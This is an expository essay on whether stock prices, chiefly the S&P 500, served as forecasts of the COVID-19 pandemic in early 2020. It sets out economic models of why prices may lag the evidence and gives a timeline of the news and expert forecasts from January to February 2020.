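# Stock prices as forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020

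## How a stock price can be read as a forecast

The S&P 500, an index of the shares of about 500 large American companies, closed at a record 3,386.15 on 19 February 2020. On 23 March it closed at 2,237.40, a fall of 34% in 23 trading days. Between those dates COVID-19 became a pandemic, and governments began closing shops, borders and schools to slow its spread.

Economists still dispute the market's record close more than the fall that followed. Health authorities had confirmed the first US case on 21 January, and on 12 February the media reported 14,000 new cases in the Chinese province of Hubei alone, as Cheng points out in *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic* (2020). Either investors had weighed this evidence sensibly and were then surprised by a series of bad news reports, or they misjudged public information and sold too late.

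The outbreak in China had little effect on share prices elsewhere. Gormsen and Koijen (2020), in *Coronavirus*, found that American, European and Japanese indices did not respond strongly to the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January. They date the sharp decline from about 20 February, when it became clear that the virus had spread to Italy, South Korea and Iran. The S&P 500 lost 10% within six trading days of its record high, according to S&P Global. Mashayekhi (2020), in *Worst day in a decade*, reported that the index fell 7% on the morning of 9 March, triggering an automatic 15-minute trading halt, and closed down 7.6%.

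On 12 March, after the US government restricted travel from Europe, the S&P 500 fell 9.5%, its worst day since 1987. It rose 9.3% the next day, when the government declared a national emergency. On 16 March the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, lost nearly 3,000 points, or 13%. The S&P 500 reached its low a week later and then rose 9.4% in a single day on news of government spending and central bank support. Choe, Veiga and Troise (2020) report that it had risen 51.5% from its low by 18 August, when it closed at 3,389.78 and passed its February record.

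### Expected payments and the discount rate

The owner of a share receives dividends, the part of its profits that a company pays out. A dividend due in ten years is worth less today than one due next month, so investors discount it. Gormsen and Koijen start from the standard formula, in which the value of the stock market is the sum of all expected future dividends, each divided by a discount factor. With a constant discount rate *r* it reads:

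price = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the dividend that investors expect in one year, D₂ the dividend in two years, and so on. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require. It is the interest rate on a safe government bond plus a risk premium, the extra return for bearing risk.

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $5 a share every year forever. The safe interest rate is 1% and the risk premium is 4%, so the discount rate is 5% and the share is worth 5/0.05 = $100. Then an epidemic breaks out. If investors now expect the company to pay only $3.33 a year, the share falls to 3.33/0.05, or about $67. Suppose instead that they still expect $5 a year, but the uncertainty frightens them and they demand a risk premium of 6.5%. The share is then worth 5/0.075, again about $67. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors expect lower profits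 or have become more averse to risk. The difference matters because, if the risk premium caused the fall, the price can return to $100 as soon as investors calm down, without anyone changing their view of the company.

A short interruption of profits, by contrast, has a surprisingly small effect on the share price. If the company skipped next year's dividend and then paid as before, the share would lose less than 5% of its value. In the actual stock market, dividends grow over time, so more of the value lies in the distant future. Gormsen and Koijen estimate that the first ten years of dividends make up only about 20% of the total. At an unchanged discount rate, losing all ten years of dividends would therefore lower prices by only about 20%, much less than the market actually fell. Investors must have expected lasting damage to profits, raised the discount rate, or done both. Dividend futures,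 contracts that pay an index's dividends for a single year, help separate these two causes.

### A stock index and a prediction market

A prediction market contract is much simpler than a stock. It pays one dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. If the contract's price is 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance of occurring expects to gain by buying, and one who thinks it has a 20% chance expects to gain by selling.

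Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the price of such a contract equals the average belief of the traders. In their basic model each trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less the richer one is, and buys this many contracts:

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

Each trader's demand is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, and negative demand means selling. Purchases and sales therefore balance only when the gaps add up to zero. Three equally rich traders with beliefs of 10%, 20% and 60% trade at 30 cents, the average of their beliefs. If the optimists are richer, their beliefs have more weight in the price. Under other assumptions about attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average, but usually by no more than about a percentage point when beliefs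 are fairly close together.

Such a price measures the average probability people assign to an event, not the share of people who think it likely. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while 62% of people in opinion polls thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that both figures were consistent with an average estimate of Bush's chances close to 55%, under every combination of beliefs and risk attitudes they tried.

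A stock index is harder to read as a forecast than a contract that paid one dollar if COVID-19 killed more than 100,000 Americans by the end of 2020. Such a contract would concern one question on one date, and anybody could score the forecast afterwards. Still, investors lose money when they forecast badly, and to that extent asset markets are what Ramelli and Wagner (2020) call "high-stakes surveys" of future outcomes.

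The level of the S&P 500 in February 2020 depended on the virus, but also on interest rates, trade policy, technology companies' sales and anything else that affects profits, so it was not a forecast about any single question. The index also has no settlement date on which a forecast could be checked against a final outcome. A shareholder collects dividends and eventually sells at another market price, which is itself a forecast. The new record in August 2020 therefore does not prove that the February price was right or the March price wrong, since by August investors knew things that nobody knew in either month.

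The index also reflects company profits rather than deaths. A disease could kill many people and barely reduce large companies' earnings, while a milder one could ruin those earnings by keeping customers at home. The size of the fall depends on which companies an index includes. By the close of 12 March the S&P 500 was 27% below its high, while S&P Global's index of small companies, which depend more on domestic sales, had fallen 34%.

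### Efficient prices and their possible failures

Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991) states the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis as "security prices fully reflect all available information". Fama considers this version surely false, because finding information and trading on it cost money. A weaker version holds that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it earned. Competition moves information into prices. When a price does not reflect some sign of higher future values, traders who notice the sign buy and bid the price up until it does, according to an account of Fama's work by Chicago Booth, his own business school. If the hypothesis holds, investors cannot expect public information alone to earn them more than the reward for bearing risk, though prices may still turn out to be wrong.

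An efficient price can fall a long way as bad news accumulates. Ignoring risk premiums, an index that would stand at 100 without a pandemic and at 70 with one is worth 97 when the evidence supports a 10% chance of a pandemic. If an upcoming report has a one-third chance of raising that probability to 30% and a two-thirds chance of reducing it to zero, the index will either fall to 91 or rise to 100. The one-third chance of losing 6 points exactly offsets the two-thirds chance of gaining 3, so selling before the report brings no expected profit. If the report is bad and more bad reports keep coming, the index eventually falls to 70, even though every price on the way down was correct given the evidence at the time. In hindsight, this gradual revelation looks like a slow reaction by the market, because a price chart doesn't show the good reports that might have come instead.

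Under-reaction produces a similar slide for a different reason. After the bad report the index falls only to 95, although the evidence warranted 91. A trader who sees this can expect it to fall another four points without any further news. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, treats such sluggishness as a clear case of predictability, because anybody could foresee the price moves that followed the news, even though the news itself was unforeseeable. Careless traders can cause under-reaction, but *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) also derives it from disagreement among traders who all update their beliefs correctly.

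In delayed selling, investors leave the index near 97 for weeks after the bad report is public and sell only later, perhaps when some minor event draws their attention to the report. Such under-reaction leads to further price moves in the same direction. Noise is price movement from trades unrelated to information about future payoffs, and it tends to reverse. For example, a fund that needs cash sells its shares, the index drops to 85, and buyers later bring it back.

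In the example, 91 was the correct price only by assumption. Any test of whether real prices are right also tests the model used to calculate the right price, which Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. If the bad report also made investors more afraid of risk, 85 might have been a reasonable price, and a later recovery as the fear faded would look the same as noise reversing. Fama concedes that tests on price histories cannot distinguish irrational swings from rational changes in required returns.

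The difficulty is smaller over short periods. A required return of 5% a year is about 0.02% a trading day, which is too little to matter when prices move by several percent. For this reason, Fama regards studies of price reactions to particular announcements as the most direct evidence on market efficiency. Short periods help less in a panic, when the risk premium may jump within a day.

### Put options, the VIX and the price of protection

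Options also show what investors feared. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2026) describes an option as a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. A put option is the right to sell, so it gains value when prices fall, and shareholders buy puts as insurance against losses. A put on the S&P 500 bought on 19 February with a fixed price of 3,000 would have paid out only if the index fell more than 11% before the contract expired. At the index's closing level on 23 March, it would have been worth 763 index points.

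The VIX combines the prices of many such contracts into an index of the volatility expected in the S&P 500 over the next 30 days. Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025) describes the calculation, which uses puts and calls (options to buy) over a wide range of fixed prices and expresses the result as a yearly percentage. Dividing that percentage by the square root of 12 gives an approximate monthly figure. The VIX closed at around 14 on 19 February, which corresponds to a typical monthly move of about 4% up or down. Its later peak of 83 corresponds to 24%. The VIX has no settlement date either, but VIX futures do, and Cheng compares the VIX futures market to a prediction market.

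Economists can also use option prices to calculate the probability of a crash, but this is a risk-neutral probability, which generally differs from what investors believe. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Market-Based Probabilities* with the example of a household that pays a lot to insure against a flood or job loss, even though it considers either event highly unlikely. Money is worth more to people when they have little of it. Suppose investors put the chance of a crash at 10%, and a dollar after a crash is worth twice as much to them as a dollar otherwise. The risk-neutral probability is then (0.10 × 2)/(0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1), or about 18%.

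The simple prediction-market model avoids this complication by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. This assumption fails in a pandemic, which also threatens their jobs, businesses and savings. A rise in the price of puts may therefore mean that investors think a crash is more likely, or that they are more eager to insure against one.

### Spread, damage and response

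An investor who wanted to value the S&P 500 in February 2020 had to forecast at least how far the disease would spread, how much economic damage it would do, and how governments and central banks would respond. Ramelli and Wagner named the spread of the disease, the policy response and individual behaviour as the unknowns that made prediction difficult. In *What the stock market tells us about the post-COVID-19 world* (2020), Wagner added how deadly the virus was and when, if ever, a vaccine would arrive.

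These forecasts cannot be separated using a single price. An index 3% below the level it would have without the virus might reflect a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share values by 30%, or a 30% chance of one that would cut them by 10%. Investors could also see a 60% chance of a pandemic that would cut share values by 15%, but expect governments to offset two thirds of that loss. All three sets of beliefs give the same index level, though the chance of a pandemic is six times as high in the third as in the first.

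Investors could therefore be right about one part of the pandemic and wrong about another. Someone who foresaw in early February that the virus would reach every continent might still have expected a bad flu season and no lockdowns. Someone who foresaw the lockdowns might have missed the rescue that followed, and would have still been betting on a further fall when the S&P 500 rose 9.4% on 24 March. Travel bans and closures cut profits at once, while public spending and central bank lending supported them. Investors who underrated both the disease and the rescue could have arrived at a sensible price because their errors offset each other.

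### What each reading of 2020 predicts

If investors pooled their forecasts reasonably and prices slid because information emerged gradually, the large falls should coincide with news that informed people did not already have, such as community spread (infection with no known link to travel or to an identified case) in countries that had seemed safe. The direction of prices after each piece of news should be unpredictable. Experts' public estimates from before 20 February, combined with plausible figures for economic damage, should justify an index near its record. And people who sold early on public information, including those who sold during earlier outbreaks that came to nothing, should have done no better as a group than luck and the reward for risk would explain.

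Cheng defends the opposing account, that investors were slow to appreciate the danger. If so, the evidence for a lower price was already public in January or early February, and the later falls should follow old news as well as new. Protection against a crash should have cost less than a careful statistical forecast would have suggested. Surveys should show investors still expecting ordinary returns after the evidence had worsened.

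Neither account of February is enough to explain what happened in March. If a higher risk premium caused most of the fall, expected dividends in the distant future should have changed little, and prices should have recovered before profits did. If noise caused it, prices should have reversed quickly, and investors should have sold heavily even assets that the virus did not threaten. Ramelli and Wagner saw something like these reversals by early March, when the market swung sharply up and down although little fundamental news seemed to alternate between good and bad from day to day. They suspected herd behaviour. Investors who sold too late in February could also have sold at too low a price in March.

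## Why prices may lag evidence when traders disagree

Long before the pandemic, economists had found reasons to doubt that good reasoning by investors is enough to keep a price up to date with the evidence. Both accounts of February 2020 rely on that assumption.

Investors can read the same case counts and still disagree because they started from different prior beliefs, the probabilities they gave an event before seeing the evidence. Hardly any investor in 2020 had traded through a severe pandemic, so few could judge from experience whether the right prior probability was 2% or 20%. Surveys from the time show that investors disagreed widely about where stocks were heading.

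### Different priors and limited money

In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015) worked out how such disagreement affects a price. Their model is a prediction market with two contracts. Applied to a pandemic, one contract pays a dollar if the pandemic happens and the other pays a dollar if it doesn't. The first costs p dollars and the second costs 1 − p. Every trader starts with equal numbers of both, which is as safe as holding cash, and can exchange one kind for the other. Nobody can borrow, so each trader can stake only a limited amount. Traders care only about their expected winnings.

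Before trading, everybody sees the same public evidence. Its strength is the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if a pandemic were coming than if it were not. Traders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × L

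With L = 9, a trader with a prior of 50% (odds of 1) ends up with odds of 9, or a probability of 90%. A trader with a prior of 25% (odds of 1/3) ends up with odds of 3, or 75%. All traders use the same L, which means they interpret the evidence the same way and disagree about the pandemic only because their priors differ.

Anyone whose updated belief is above the price puts all their money into the pandemic contract, and anyone whose belief is below it buys the opposite contract. Between the two groups stands the marginal trader, whose updated belief exactly equals the price. Running Bayes' rule backwards shows that this trader's prior must have been p/((1 − p)L + p). Let G(q) be the share of all the money that belongs to traders with priors of q or less. The market is then in balance when:

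p = 1 − G( p / ((1 − p)L + p) )

The right-hand side is the share of the money spent on pandemic contracts. It has to equal the price because there is one pandemic contract for every dollar in the market. If each contract costs 75 cents, buying them all takes three quarters of the money.

Now suppose that the traders' money is spread evenly over all priors from 0 to 1, so that G(q) is simply q. The condition becomes 1 − p = p/((1 − p)L + p), which rearranges to (p/(1 − p))² = L, or:

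p/(1 − p) = √L

Without evidence, L is 1 and the contract trades at 50 cents. If the evidence is nine times as likely when a pandemic is coming as when one is not, L is 9, the price implies odds of √9 = 3 to 1, and the contract trades at 75 cents. An observer with a prior of one half who sees the same evidence and also applies Bayes' rule puts the probability of a pandemic at 90%.

A price of 90 cents would leave contracts unsold. Only traders with priors above 50% would want the pandemic contract at that price, and their half of the money would buy just 56% of the contracts. The price has to be low enough to attract traders who began as sceptics. At 75 cents, everyone with a prior above 25% buys, so the marginal trader's prior has dropped from 50% to 25%. Evidence for a pandemic raises the contract's price, so the traders who believed in it most can afford fewer contracts and the rest go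 to traders who were more sceptical.

The lag grows with disagreement. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a formula for other spreads of opinion around one half, using a single number, γ, to measure how tightly the priors cluster. The even spread has γ = 1. With γ = 4, the same evidence raises the price to about 85 cents. With γ = 1/4, most traders are nearly certain one way or the other, and the price rises only to 61 cents.

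Prices also respond too little to evidence against a pandemic. If L is 1/9, the observer's estimate falls to 10% but the price falls only to 25 cents. Gamblers call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias. Outcomes with high prices happen more often than the prices imply, and outcomes with low prices happen less often. In the model, markets can therefore overrate disasters as well as underrate them. If most of the evidence about a virus had been reassuring, a bet on a pandemic would be overpriced.

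"Too much" and "too little" here are relative to an observer whose prior is one half. The marginal trader, whose prior is 25%, considers 75 cents exactly right. The model doesn't show that the observer's prior is better. The case for using it comes mainly from betting markets, where researchers can compare many prices with how often the events happened, which they can't do for a single pandemic.

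### What happens after the market opens

The figures of 50 and 75 cents describe two markets that open under different evidence, rather than one market before and after a news report. Once a market has opened, its price responds fully to new evidence. The evidence multiplies the odds implied by the price by its likelihood ratio, as Bayes' rule requires. Nobody needs to trade again, because the optimists have already staked everything they have and new evidence shifts every trader's odds by the same factor.

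The opening lag nevertheless affects later prices. Suppose the market has opened at 75 cents and a second report is due. The report has a three-quarters chance of being alarming if a pandemic is coming and a one-quarter chance if not. An alarming report triples the odds and raises the price to 90 cents, while a reassuring one divides the odds by three and lowers the price to 50 cents. The marginal trader puts the chance of an alarming report at 62.5% and so expects an average price of 75 cents, which is today's price. The observer, who already puts the chance of a pandemic at 90%, puts the chance of an alarming report at 70% and expects an average price of 78 cents. The observer therefore thinks the price has risen too little and will probably rise further. Financial economists call this tendency of prices to keep moving in the same direction momentum.

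The same disagreement also causes a later reversal. After an alarming report, the observer's estimate is 96%, 6 points above the new price of 90 cents. After a reassuring report, it is 75%, 25 points above the new price of 50 cents. The observer therefore expects that, on average, the market will recover all of its fall by the time the outcome is known but add little to a rise. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this negative relation between middle and final price changes holds generally when the spread of priors and the evidence are symmetric between the two outcomes.

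In this model, prices drift only when further news arrives. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of football betting that are consistent with this. Ricard Gil and Steven Levitt found that prices during the 2002 World Cup reacted strongly but incompletely to goals, and that price changes tended to continue in the same direction. Karen Croxson and James Reade found no drift during half-time, when nothing happens on the pitch. The model could therefore explain stock prices that started too high in early 2020 and then fell on average with each new report, but not prices that failed to react to alarming reports for weeks and then fell when nothing new had happened.

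Stock exchanges were already open before January 2020. The model allows for this to some extent, because it assumes that the first public evidence creates the disagreement. Investors had no opinions about the virus to trade on before anyone had heard of it.

### When the lag disappears

The cap on each trader's money seems peculiar to small prediction markets. Ottaviani and Sørensen noted in their 2009 version that the Iowa Electronic Markets, which a university runs for teaching and research, limited each trader to $500. That version also shows that prices still lag when traders hold the evidence privately, provided everyone can infer it from the price.

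The lag also appears when traders can bet as much as they like but take smaller risks as they become poorer. The three traders from Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, who traded at 30 cents, behave this way. If they see evidence with L = 9 before trading, their beliefs of 10%, 20% and 60% become 50%, 69% and 93%, and the price is 71 cents. An observer with a prior of 30% would reach 79%. The gap is smaller than in the example with capped stakes, but the reason is similar. A higher price reduces what the optimists can buy with their money, so they take smaller risks and the sceptics' opinions gain influence.

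The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, which economists often assume because it simplifies the mathematics. A trader with this trait risks the same number of dollars on a given bet whether she owns $1,000 or $1 million. Price changes then don't affect how much risk anyone takes, and the price moves exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires, starting from a kind of average prior. The lag returns if even some of these traders run out of money to bet. If traders took smaller risks as they grew richer, the price could react too strongly. Ottaviani and Sørensen think it is realistic to assume the opposite, that richer people accept larger risks.

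The lag also disappears if traders are limited in the number of contracts they may hold rather than the money they may bet, because optimists can then buy as many contracts at a high price as at a low one. The lag therefore depends on optimists being able to afford fewer contracts as the price rises.

A stock index differs from this market in two ways. First, it can end up at any of thousands of levels, and when there are more than two outcomes, news favouring one can shift the relative prices of the others so much that the favoured outcome's price overreacts. Second, shareholders start out exposed to the event. Someone who expects a pandemic but owns a lot of stock may sell only to bring her holdings down to a comfortable level. Ottaviani and Sørensen can extend their result to traders with unequal starting positions if those positions are unrelated to prior beliefs and if attitudes to risk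 follow a particular family of formulas. Neither condition is certain to hold for shareholders, and the first is doubtful because optimists presumably own more shares than pessimists.

### Pessimists who cannot sell short

A pessimist who owns no shares can bet against a company by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises the economist Edward Miller's 1977 argument that when short selling is difficult, the price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority of potential investors.

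Suppose four equally rich investors value a share at $60, $80, $100 and $120, and the company has issued only enough shares for two of them. The two optimists buy everything, and the price settles at about $100, although the average valuation is $90. The pessimists can refuse to buy but cannot push the price lower. Then worrying news arrives, and the pessimists cut their valuations to $30 and $50 while the optimists keep theirs unchanged. The average valuation falls to $75, but the price stays at $100 unless the optimists lose confidence too.

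Joseph Chen, Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein studied how many investors own each stock. According to CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns (Digest Summary)* (2003), they reasoned that when few investors own a stock, many pessimists are probably staying out of it, so a drop in the number of owners should forecast poor returns. *Securities Lending, Shorting, and Pricing* (Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2001) presents a related model in which pessimists must search for shares to borrow. In this model, the price starts high and falls over time, and it falls more when investors disagree more. The price can even start above the most optimistic buyer's valuation of the company, because an owner can also earn fees by lending out the shares.

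Researchers have not settled whether disagreement leads to low returns in practice. *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists many earlier studies that found higher returns with greater disagreement, perhaps because investors want compensation for disagreement as a risk. There is also a theoretical objection to Miller. If everyone knows that pessimists are missing from the market, careful buyers should suspect that the pessimists know something and lower their bids. This correction works when people disagree because they have different information, but not when they merely have different priors.

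Miller's argument applies poorly to the S&P 500 in February 2020. Investors who expected the index to fall could buy put options on it, and the millions of people who already owned stocks could sell them without borrowing shares. The argument applies better to individual companies whose shares were hard to borrow.

### News that spreads slowly

In the models so far, everybody sees the evidence at once. In *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999), news instead spreads through a population of "newswatchers", who study companies but ignore prices.

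Suppose a piece of bad news should lower an index by 12 points. The news comes in four parts worth 3 points each, and there are four equally large groups of newswatchers. Each group learns a different part on the first day and one more part each day after that. The price falls by 3 points a day and reaches the right level on the fourth day, when every group knows all four parts. If the newswatchers looked at prices, they could infer from each other's sales that there was more bad news, and the price would fall the whole 12 points on the first day.

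Hong and Stein then add momentum traders, who know nothing about the news and follow recent price changes. They sell when the price has started to fall, which speeds up the adjustment. But they cannot tell whether a fall came from news or from earlier momentum traders. Some sell after the price has reached the right level, so it falls too far and later recovers. Early momentum traders profit at the expense of these late ones.

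Neither group is fully rational, since each ignores freely available information. Hong and Stein also point out that their basic model concerns information that starts out private, and that they need a further assumption to explain a slow response to a public announcement. This limits what the basic model can explain about January 2020, when newspapers around the world printed the Chinese case counts. But an understanding of what the counts implied for hospitals, airlines or American shops may have spread much more slowly than the counts themselves.

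### Informed traders who wait for company

Investors may also know that a price is too high and still not act. In April 1999 the travel website Priceline.com had a stock market value of $30 billion, more than all the major US airlines combined. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, use Priceline as an example of a stock that professionals widely considered overpriced, and ask why they didn't sell enough of it to bring the price down.

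In one model of why prices lag evidence, no single trader can correct the price. Traders who haven't noticed the news keep buying at the old price until enough informed traders have sold. Suppose that 100 funds could profit from the error, that the price drops once 30 of them have sold, and that one more fund discovers the error each day. A fund that has just discovered it doesn't know whether it is among the first or the last. Betting against the price costs money every day, for example in fees for borrowed shares, and a fund that moves early may pay these costs for weeks before enough others join in. It therefore waits, and because other funds do the same, the correction is delayed further. They can't wait forever, because any fund that hasn't sold when the price drops misses the profit.

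The pricing error can persist even after every fund knows about it, because no fund can be sure how much the others know about one another. The delay is shorter when the error is larger or when betting against it costs less. Betting on a fall usually costs more than betting on a rise, so the model could explain why prices reflect bad news more slowly than good news.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) apply the same idea to a price that keeps rising above its proper value. Waiting to sell is then profitable in itself, as long as the trader gets out before the crash. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew in early 2000 that internet stocks were overvalued but expected the boom to last a little longer than it did. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he later said.

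In such a market, a public event or a sudden price drop can set off far more selling than the new information justifies, because it prompts informed traders to act at the same time. The outbreak in Italy could have had this effect in February 2020. This explanation requires that many large investors already believed in early February that stocks were too expensive given the virus, and that there were enough unsuspecting buyers for them to sell to. Researchers can test both conditions with records of what investors believed and traded.

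### Selling that reveals what others think

Trading can also change prices without any outside news. In *Rational Asset-Price Movements without News*, Romer (1993) argues that investors learn from the trading itself, which may explain why stocks crashed in October 1987 without an event of matching importance. In one of his two models, investors are unsure how good other investors' information is. In the other, many people hold small pieces of information that small trading costs discourage them from using.

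An investor worried about the virus in early February 2020 might have kept her shares because she took the high price as a sign that better-informed people were calm. If others then sold more than she expected at that price, she would learn that they had been worried too, or that the price had never been based on much knowledge. She could then sensibly sell on a day without any medical news. Until then, the price would not have reflected investors' worries, even though none of them had made a mistake.

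Gorton and Dow (1991), in *Trading, Communication and the Response of Price to New Information*, reach a similar conclusion in a model with two traders and information that is hard to interpret. As the traders learn from each other's trades, they may revise their beliefs first in one direction and then in the other, even though nothing new has happened. Sharp price swings therefore do not prove that traders are acting irrationally, but they are not evidence of this kind of learning either.

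### Expecting others to change their minds

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the lag disappears if traders have constant absolute risk aversion. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2023), in *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability*, find a lag even under that assumption. The traders in the second model have no money limits and learn from prices, and their only error is that each trusts his own information more than other people's.

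In their example, all traders have good news about a share and agree that it is worth $30. Each thinks the others reached this figure partly by relying too much on their own poor information, and will lower their estimates when they learn more. Each therefore wants to sell now and buy back later at a lower price, and this selling keeps today's price below $30. Bad news has the opposite effect. If all traders agree that an index should fall from 100 to 91, each expects the others to become less pessimistic and buys in the hope of selling to them later at a higher price. This buying keeps the index above 91.

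The size of the lag depends on how differently traders rate their own and other people's information. Suppose there are 100 traders, and each gives his own information a precision of 1 and everyone else's a precision of 0.01. In the simplest version of the model, which has two rounds of trading, the formula implies that the price moves about 84% of the way to the traders' average valuation, so the index would fall by about 7.5 points instead of 9. If traders trusted all information equally, it would fall by the full 9 points. More frequent trading makes the lag larger.

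In the model by Kyle and colleagues, traders' guesses about what others will think make prices move too little. John Maynard Keynes thought such guessing made prices swing too much. He compared investors to newspaper readers trying to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest.

The model's timescale makes it hard to apply to 2020. When Kyle and colleagues fit it to data, price movements tend to continue for one to two years, and the momentum that Hong and Stein set out to explain lasts three to twelve months. The S&P 500 fell from its record high to its low in 23 trading days. The same mechanism may operate over a month, but the evidence from longer periods does not show that it does.

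### What each mechanism predicts

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the price lags the evidence even though traders interpret it correctly. A slow market reaction in February 2020 would therefore not be enough to show that investors misjudged public information. They could have reasoned well while the price summarized their forecasts poorly. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing what individual investors believed and how they traded, as well as how the index moved.

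The table applies each mechanism to bad news about a pandemic. These theories are mainly about how a single asset's price moves, so the predictions about options are inferences from their logic. "Cheap" means priced below what a neutral observer of the evidence would pay, after allowing for the extra that investors pay for protection.

| Mechanism | Price drift | Option prices | Who sells |
|---|---|---|---|
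| Different priors and limited money (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | Further falls on average as more news arrives, then a partial reversal; no drift without news | Puts cheap after alarming evidence, expensive after reassuring evidence | Moderate sceptics about the pandemic, when they first trade on the evidence; almost nobody afterwards |
| Pessimists who cannot sell short (Miller) | Price too high at first, then a decline as optimists lose confidence | Puts expensive, if pessimists buy them instead of selling short | Existing owners who change their minds |
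| Slowly spreading news (Hong and Stein) | Steady falls while the news spreads, then an overshoot and recovery | Puts cheap until the news has spread | People who learn the news early, followed by trend followers |
| Informed traders who wait (Abreu and Brunnermeier) | Little movement, then a sudden fall that a minor event may trigger | Puts cheap during the wait, unless informed traders buy them; a jump when selling begins | Informed traders, close together in time, to less attentive buyers |
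| Trading that reveals beliefs (Romer) | Large moves without outside news; no predictable direction beforehand | Little warning; puts rise together with the selling | Investors who learn from other people's sales |
| Expecting others to revise (Kyle and colleagues) | Further falls, larger when disagreement and trading are greater | Puts rise too little at first, because prices swing less | Traders with the gloomiest information of their own, to those who expect the gloom to fade |

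## January to 19 February 2020: rising case counts and record stock prices

The S&P 500 reached its record on 19 February, seven weeks after China reported cases of pneumonia in the city of Wuhan to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December 2019. Investors had been able to follow the outbreak in the news during those weeks. The table lists the main announcements alongside the closing level of the index.

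| Trading day | Public evidence | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | First trading day after China reported the Wuhan cases | 3,258 |
| 21 January | First US trading day after China confirmed human-to-human transmission; first confirmed US case | 3,321 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 3,326 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international health emergency | 3,284 |
| 3 February | First trading day after the New York Times reported that experts expected a pandemic | 3,249 |
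| 13 February | First trading day after Hubei reported about 14,000 new cases at once | 3,374 |
| 19 February | Deaths in China exceed 2,000 | 3,386 |

The index reacted at first, falling about 3% between 17 and 31 January, roughly what a 10% chance of a 30% loss would justify. It regained the whole loss over the next three trading days, although the medical news had not improved much.

Some of the evidence was hard to interpret. On 16 January officials in Wuhan were still saying they had found no new cases for two weeks, according to the University of Alabama's *Museum of America in the Pandemic Year, 2020*. Four days later Zhong Nanshan, who led the Chinese government's team of medical experts, confirmed that the virus passed between people and had infected hospital staff. Most of Hubei's alarming jump in cases on 12 February came from a change in counting, as officials had begun to include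 patients whom doctors had diagnosed from lung scans without a laboratory test.

### What experts and forecasters expected

In January, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person in Wuhan had infected 2.6 others on average, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.5. An outbreak shrinks only if each case leads to less than one new case, so control measures had to prevent at least 1.6 of every 2.6 infections, or 62%. According to a University of Washington summary, a model by Read and colleagues predicted more than 190,000 cases in Wuhan alone by 4 February. In this model, even a nearly complete ban on travel to and from the city would have reduced the outbreak elsewhere by only about a quarter.

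Official counts were far lower. Caixin Global's *Coronavirus Latest* (2020) reported 14,411 confirmed infections and 304 deaths in China by the end of 1 February. SARS, a related virus that spread in 2002 and 2003, caused 8,098 confirmed cases in nine months.

The clearest public warning appeared on 2 February in the New York Times article *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say* (McNeil, 2020). It quoted Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious disease institute, as saying that the virus "almost certainly is going to be a pandemic". Thomas Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought containment increasingly unlikely. But Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergency responses, saw evidence that countries could still contain the virus, and William Schaffner of Vanderbilt University doubted that it would spread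 widely where public health systems were alert.

These experts were forecasting how far the disease would spread, and were much less sure how much harm it would do. Asked whether the pandemic would be catastrophic, Fauci said he didn't know. About 2% of known patients had died, but McNeil noted that this figure would probably fall as doctors found more mild cases. The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed about 285,000 people, fewer than seasonal flu normally does, while the 1918 flu pandemic killed at least 20 million. An investor who fully believed Fauci still had to decide whether the new disease would be more like the flu of 2009 or that of 1918.

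Volunteers also forecast the number of infections on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities. When the question *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) closed on 10 February, the combined forecast of 73 users gave a 79% chance of more than 100,000 infections before 2021. The question concerned estimated infections rather than confirmed cases, and some epidemiologists already put the true number at 100,000 or more, so the forecast was less bold than it may seem. The site's follow-up question, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), has a final median forecast of 331 million, but that figure dates from late March and doesn't show what users believed in February.

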